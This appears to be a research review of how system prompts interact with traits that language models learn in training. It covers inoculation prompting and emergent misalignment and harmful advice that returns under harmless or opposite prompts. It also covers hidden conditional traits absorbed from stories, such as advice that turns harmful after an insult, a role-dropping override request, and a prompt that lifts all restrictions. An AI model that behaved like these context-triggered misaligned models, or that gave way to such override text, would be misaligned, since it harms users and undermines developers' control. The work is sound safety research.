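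A trait can become tied to a context without any inoculation prompt, because harmless examples in the training data can teach a model where not to show it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 25% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. They trained another model on one-fifth poisonous fish recipes and four-fifths safe recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

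The leak is smaller when the training answers are closer to what the model would have written itself. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. With the answers GPT-4.1 had written, a harmless variant of the prompt and one with the opposite meaning had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1.

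Both conditions are common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that kind of training, and the company has begun to use the method for Claude. But the researchers measured the reduction without the training prompt, so it doesn't show how much misbehaviour the prompt would bring back.

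### An invented word as the prompt

If ordinary words in a system prompt can set off an inoculated trait, an invented word might be safer. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, using a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and taught it the token's meaning during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. For this they used synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special mode named by the token and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in this mode.

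Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had skipped the mid-training. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless features of the training answers, such as being in German or Shakespearean English, still carried over. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. The new method did not work consistently in a smaller model from the same family.

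The invented word did not prevent leaks:

| System prompt in the test | Harmful advice | Misbehaviour on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before the harmful fine-tuning, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%. The documents had to explain the new word in familiar terms, which may have connected it to words like "quarantine" and "sandbox".

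O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the unsafe behaviour in the documents with harmless habits, such as relating every question to baking. This still reduced misbehaviour, but by less. Conditionalization could account for that part of the effect, but it can't account for the whole effect, because a model given the same system prompts without the special mid-training showed no reduction.

### Traits absorbed from characters in stories

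A system prompt can also bring out a trait that the model learned without a system prompt, from text about a character who has it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave such advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories only, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

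To find out which characters influence a model most, the researchers trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on two sets of stories. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. In the same situation, the model showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. They also swapped the quirks, so the difference did not come from bees being easier to learn than crows.

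A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the preference. The model had therefore learned both quirks, and its current persona determined which one appeared. In another test, the rival character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and wrote in lists. As system prompts added these features one by one, that character's quirk generally became more common and the ordinary helper's quirk became less common.

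Less obvious similarities had an effect too. In one pair of story sets, the helpers differed only in the university named on objects such as cups and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirk of the helpers linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time and the quirk of the other helpers 21.7% of the time. *Story Imprinting* concludes that the model represents its assistant character as more like people from elite universities.

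### Similarity between prompts as an explanation

The leaks may occur because models generalise across prompts by similarity, much as exemplar theory says people classify new items. If so, the trait should return more strongly the closer a new prompt is to the training prompt. The gradual shift between characters in *Story Imprinting* is the best evidence for this, and the near-100% rate under the exact prompt from the Hitler experiment also fits.

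The similarity cannot lie in what a prompt tells the model to do, since prompts with the opposite meaning also worked. "You write secure code" shares a topic and most of its words with "You write insecure code", but it has little in common with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the prompt used in training. The secure-code prompt may resemble the training examples, which were all about code. The truth-seeking prompt is harder to explain. Critics of exemplar models have long objected that if researchers can choose after the fact which features count as similar, the explanation can fit almost any result.

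A rule could produce some of the same leaks. A model might have learned to adopt the Hitler persona whenever a system prompt mentions role-playing or characters, whatever else the prompt contains. The small transformers studied by Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues generalised by rule from information in their weights, and an inoculated trait is also stored in the weights. A version of their blue-circle test that used features of prompts instead of colour and shape could separate the two explanations, but none of these studies ran one.

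## System prompts against trained character

Developers can give a language model a character by training it or by describing the character in a system prompt. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) found that a trained character usually persists better when someone asks the model to drop it. But models also learn to obey system prompts through training, so when a prompt conflicts with a trained character, the conflict is partly between two results of training.

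### One character, three methods

Maiya and colleagues wrote short constitutions for eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They gave every persona to three open models that already worked as assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

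Training starts with distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The smaller model answers the same questions without the constitution. A method called direct preference optimisation then makes the in-character answer more probable relative to the ordinary one. For each pair of answers, the main part of the loss is:

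−ln σ(β·(Δ_character − Δ_ordinary))

Each Δ is the change in that answer's log-probability since training began, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β was 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.13 if training raises the log-probability of the in-character answer by 10 and lowers that of the other answer by 10. The training examples leave out the system prompt, so the smaller model learns to behave as the larger one did when prompted, without needing the prompt itself.

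In the next stage, introspection, the distilled model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as letters and encyclopedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on this data, hoping to teach it details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

The other two methods used the same constitutions. For prompting, the original model received the constitution in its system prompt. For activation steering, the researchers recorded how that prompt changed the model's activations, then ran the model without the prompt and added the main direction of change to its activations.

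### Asking the model to drop the role

Each version of each model answered 500 prompts from a dataset not used in training. It then answered them again with each of eight added requests, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." This second round gave 4,000 answers for every combination of model, persona and method.

To score the answers, Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT, to guess which of the eleven personas had produced an answer. They trained one such classifier for each of the three models, on answers given without the added requests. The score, called F1, combines precision P (the share of answers assigned to a persona that really belong to it) and recall R (the share of a persona's answers that the classifier finds):

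F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among eleven equally common personas scores about 0.09.

The added requests frequently turned prompted personas back into a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training had the highest average score across the three models, and using both training stages worked better than distillation alone.

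Two further tests compared the methods in other ways. In one, the original model answered a question in its ordinary style, and a trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." In the other, GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two answers was more coherent:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona score after an ordinary reply, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
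| Persona score after an ordinary reply, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Trained answer judged more coherent than prompted one | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Trained answer judged more coherent than steered one | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The coherence results may favour training, because the judge was the same model that had written the in-character answers for distillation.

The wording of the eight requests also favoured training. Five of them ask the model to respond naturally, normally or in whatever way feels most like itself. If training has made sarcasm the model's normal style, a sarcastic answer arguably complies. The other three ask for a neutral style or for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which conflicts with most of the trained personas. Because the reported scores average over all eight requests, they are good evidence that training changes what a model treats as its default,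 which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to test, but weaker evidence that a trained character resists a direct instruction to behave differently.

Another of their experiments shows that when a system prompt leaves a choice open, the trained character fills it in. The researchers prompted the model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without naming it. They used 25,000 answers to rank about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

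None of these tests gave a model with a trained persona a system prompt for a different one. *Side Effects of Character Training* comes closer by adding prompts to models with a trained character, which it treats as a way to reduce harmful behaviour. It also reports that most of the trained models acquired the intended values, but with side effects.

### Training compared with up to 32 examples

The advantage of training over prompting is smaller when nobody asks the model to drop the character. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions came from someone with one belief about themselves, either that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of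 one of these.

They then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. The analysis covered only kinds of question absent from training, such as how the person copes or why an event happened. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average.

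For comparison, Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt instead, in five ways: one sentence, a description of 58 to 84 words, and that description followed by 8, 16 or 32 of the training examples.

| Source of the belief | Increase in choosing it |
|---|---|
| Training, tested under the system prompt used in training | 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points |
| Training, tested with a standard assistant prompt or none | 44% to 88% of that increase |
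| The best of the five prompts for each model | 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points |

The ranges overlap, but parts of the design favoured the prompts. The researchers picked the best prompt for each model after seeing the results, and the description named some of the habits the questionnaire measured. The second row shows that some of the trained belief depended on the training prompt, which had described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The other two settings changed the context without contradicting the belief.

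The belief also affected behaviour. On factual questions that both versions of a model could answer, the version trained to believe it was incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the version trained to believe it was capable. Prompts reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, on tasks related to competence.

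Prompting and training may still work differently. Wu and colleagues checked whether models were just choosing replies that resembled the training text in meaning. After they controlled for this resemblance, the effect of a trained belief remained, but the effect of the persona description almost disappeared (its coefficient fell from 0.28 to 0.02). The small transformers showed a somewhat similar difference, generalising by rule from their weights and by resemblance from their context. The parallel is loose, because Wu and colleagues' analysis was exploratory and the persona description contained no examples to compare.

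### System prompts and accidental habits

Training can also leave a model with unintended habits. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect but gave 13 as the correct sum. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, attribute such errors to the way developers assemble training data from separate sets, each with its own purpose. If one set is meant to teach a model to correct false claims, and most of the questions in that set share a format, the model may learn to contradict anything in that format.

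Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for ordinary prompts to which a model responds inappropriately, such as by contradicting a true statement or writing code that nobody wanted. Of the 75 prompts that each search produced, 52% led Claude Haiku 4.5 to wrongly contradict the user, compared with 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search selected these prompts, the percentages don't measure error rates in everyday use. But the habits were stable across rewordings. Most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of answers when the researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version.

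Those tests used no system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude models, so Murray and colleagues repeated the search and the rewording test using those prompts. Failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but did not disappear.

The published prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail, so the models may simply have followed them. But extra text alone can weaken a habit that a model learned from short, bare questions. Murray and colleagues showed this with Tülu 3, an open model whose training data are public. From training examples in which the model rejects false claims about inventions, it had learned to deny true ones too, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The habit weakened when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were the same training examples. Examples of an unusual persona, by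 contrast, make that persona more likely. Testing Claude with an equally long system prompt on an irrelevant subject would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

### What a system prompt changes inside a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how far system prompts alter a model's internal activity. They ran 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 general questions, with no system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts. For every layer, they compared the activations with and without the prompt using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

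CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations for the same question without and with the prompt, after subtracting each column's average. A value of 1 means that the tokens keep the same relations to one another, even if the whole pattern has rotated or changed in scale. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the share of changed layers depended strongly on the type of prompt:

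| Type of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

The models encoded the safety prompts despite the small figure for them. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from any layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions without reorganising their computation around them, and that this is why safety based on system prompts is fragile.

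The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The questions were general, so a safety instruction would seldom have called for a different answer. The models had also already learned to refuse harmful requests, so a prompt telling them to do so might not change much. The persona prompts fit this explanation, since "Shakespearean actor" changed 61.2% of layers and "kindergarten teacher" only 36.2%. CKA is also insensitive to small changes in the activations. Halving a small change cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter of its size, so a narrow change that decides whether a model refuses could have almost no effect on CKA.

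Usama and Chang also found that safety prompts and an instruction lifting all restrictions produced nearly identical patterns across layers, with a correlation of 0.997. The two therefore affected the same layers by similar amounts, but they could still have had different effects, because CKA does not record whether they pushed the activations in the same direction or in opposite ones.

The evidence is stronger for format. On ten coding questions, Usama and Chang replaced the activations in the five most changed layers with those from a run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the amount of code in the output more than the same replacement in the five least changed layers did. The most changed layers therefore help carry out at least some instructions.

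### Obeying a system prompt is also trained

Learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to treat instructions at the top of a conversation as binding. Later training does, for example on conversations in which the system prompt and the user disagree and the target answer follows the system prompt. Gradient descent then stores the system prompt's priority over the user in the weights, as it does any other disposition. The model therefore follows the system prompt because of its training, even though the prompt's text is in the context.

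A system prompt can therefore fail because the trained character is strong or because the habit of obeying system prompts is weak. In the prior-and-evidence model, a strong character means a low prior for the requested behaviour, and a weak habit means that each instruction supplies little evidence. It would help to distinguish the two causes if the same language model were also given a system instruction that conflicts with no trained trait, such as a request for one-paragraph answers. Models may well differ in how strongly they tend to obey system prompts. Across all 20 prompts, system prompts changed 3.6% of the layers in one of Usama and Chang's models and 68.8% in another.

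The 2025 test by Maiya and colleagues also measures this ranking, because the persona was in the system prompt and the request to drop it came with the user's question. A model that always put the system prompt first would have stayed in character, but the models often dropped the persona when asked. The three models were small, and the experiment doesn't show how much training they had received in ranking instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well such training can work.

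*Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a better indication of what training can add. It measures how much of a steering method's effect remains when other text in the conversation works against it. Prompts kept 26% of their effect in one ordinary 3-billion-parameter assistant and 19% in another, but 85% in a model fine-tuned to respond to such prompts. Two methods that build the control into pre-training kept 88% and 92%. The models also differed in other ways, so training may not account for the whole gap. The comparison methods largely failed under stronger pressure.

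Research on larger models is mixed. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 that make claims about system-level instructions. Some report that these instructions reduce unsafe answers or settle conflicts between values as intended. Others report that models remain unsafe despite explicit directions, or follow values from training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user defines. The review catalogues these claims but does not estimate how often the instructions work. Neumann and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not consistently support treating system prompts as a stable means of control, although some policymakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to treat them that way.

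### What developers permit

Companies that train models also publish rules about what a system prompt may change. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain.

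When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec, it described most of the document as guidelines that developers and users can override. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the new version drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can depend more on users' preferences. A system prompt can therefore set a tone, a persona or a subject, but it has no authority to remove OpenAI's safety limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

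Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists three kinds of "principal" for Claude: Anthropic, operators who build products on the model, and users. Operators write the system prompts. *Claude's constitution* allows them to give Claude another name and personality, restrict it to certain tasks and adjust many of its defaults, but they cannot use a persona to remove its core principles or turn it against users. The rules also cover requests that the system prompt does not mention. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* discusses an example in which an operator has set Claude up for customer service on one software product, and a user asks a general coding question. Claude can usually help, because the operator would probably want it to.

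What a system prompt can change may differ from what a developer's rules allow it to change. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. An operator may legitimately want a model that never contradicts correct arithmetic, but Anthropic's own system prompts did not completely remove such habits. Conversely, harmless system prompts made inoculated models misbehave again, although no developer's rules would permit it.

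Developers' rules about what a system prompt may change also affect what it can change, because developers use those rules in training. If a company trains a model to accept a new tone from a system prompt but keep its safety limits, the model's tone becomes easier to change and its limits harder. A prompt's success in changing tone is then poor evidence that it could change a value.

### From labels to dispositions

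Experiments with characters and labels suggest that networks store frequent items in their weights, rely more on context when their training data are varied, and follow a context more when it has been reliable. The direct evidence that these three findings apply to system prompts and trained character is uneven.

Frequency has the best support. Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's denial of true claims about inventions to about 250 training examples that correctly denied false ones. The habit weakened when they retrained the model without those examples or with added examples that accepted true claims. Wu and colleagues mixed neutral reactions into their training data, and the belief became more distinct as the share of reactions expressing it rose. Replacing reactions with ones from a different negative belief weakened the belief further, so consistency also matters.

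A habit's strength probably depends on how often it appears among similar prompts, rather than in the data as a whole. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples taught it who had made it, yet it sometimes said its own maker had built other companies' models. Those 220 were the only examples about its identity, so little else in the data conflicted with them. This fits the theory of a gate between memory and context, in which practice on each item counts separately.

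These experiments measured how strong a habit became, but not how well it held up against a system prompt with contrary instructions. Researchers have tested this kind of conflict for facts, and found that some language models relied on what they learned in training over the context more often for frequently mentioned countries. Applying that result to a trained character is still an analogy.

**Variety** is harder to carry over, because it is unclear what a character's "label" would be. In the Omniglot experiments, variety made labels harder to memorise. But when a persona is shown in many different conversations, the same trait appears in all of them, so each new conversation gives the model more practice at it. Adding the introspection stage made personas more durable, and Maiya and colleagues describe its conversations as especially diverse. The stage also added about 8 million tokens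 of training, though, so variety may not be the cause. Rephrasing inoculation prompts in thousands of ways did change how far traits spread beyond those prompts, but there the instruction varied rather than the character.

**The reliability of the context** has the least direct support. By analogy, a model should follow system prompts more if they consistently described the right answer during its training. The 85% figure in *Steerable by Design* points this way, but it comes from a single fine-tuned model, not a comparison of models trained on prompts of varying accuracy. The evidence about facts is also mixed. One study found that context had less influence on answers about changeable facts, even though a model's memory of them should be less reliable.

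Label tasks also leave out features that affect dispositions, such as who is speaking. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences to Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. The belief they expressed spread to other kinds of question by 22.0 percentage points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. A theory that counts only how often an item appears would predict no difference. A system prompt also usually describes a behaviour instead of demonstrating it, and the attention heads that handle instructions only partly overlap with those that learn from examples.

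To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same trait, varying the number of examples and how often the accompanying system prompts were accurate. They could then use a system prompt to instruct each copy to show the opposite trait. If the label tasks are a good guide, copies trained on more examples should resist the instruction more, and copies trained with accurate prompts should resist it less. The copies trained with accurate prompts should also follow unrelated system instructions better, which would show that training had strengthened obedience rather than weakened the trait.
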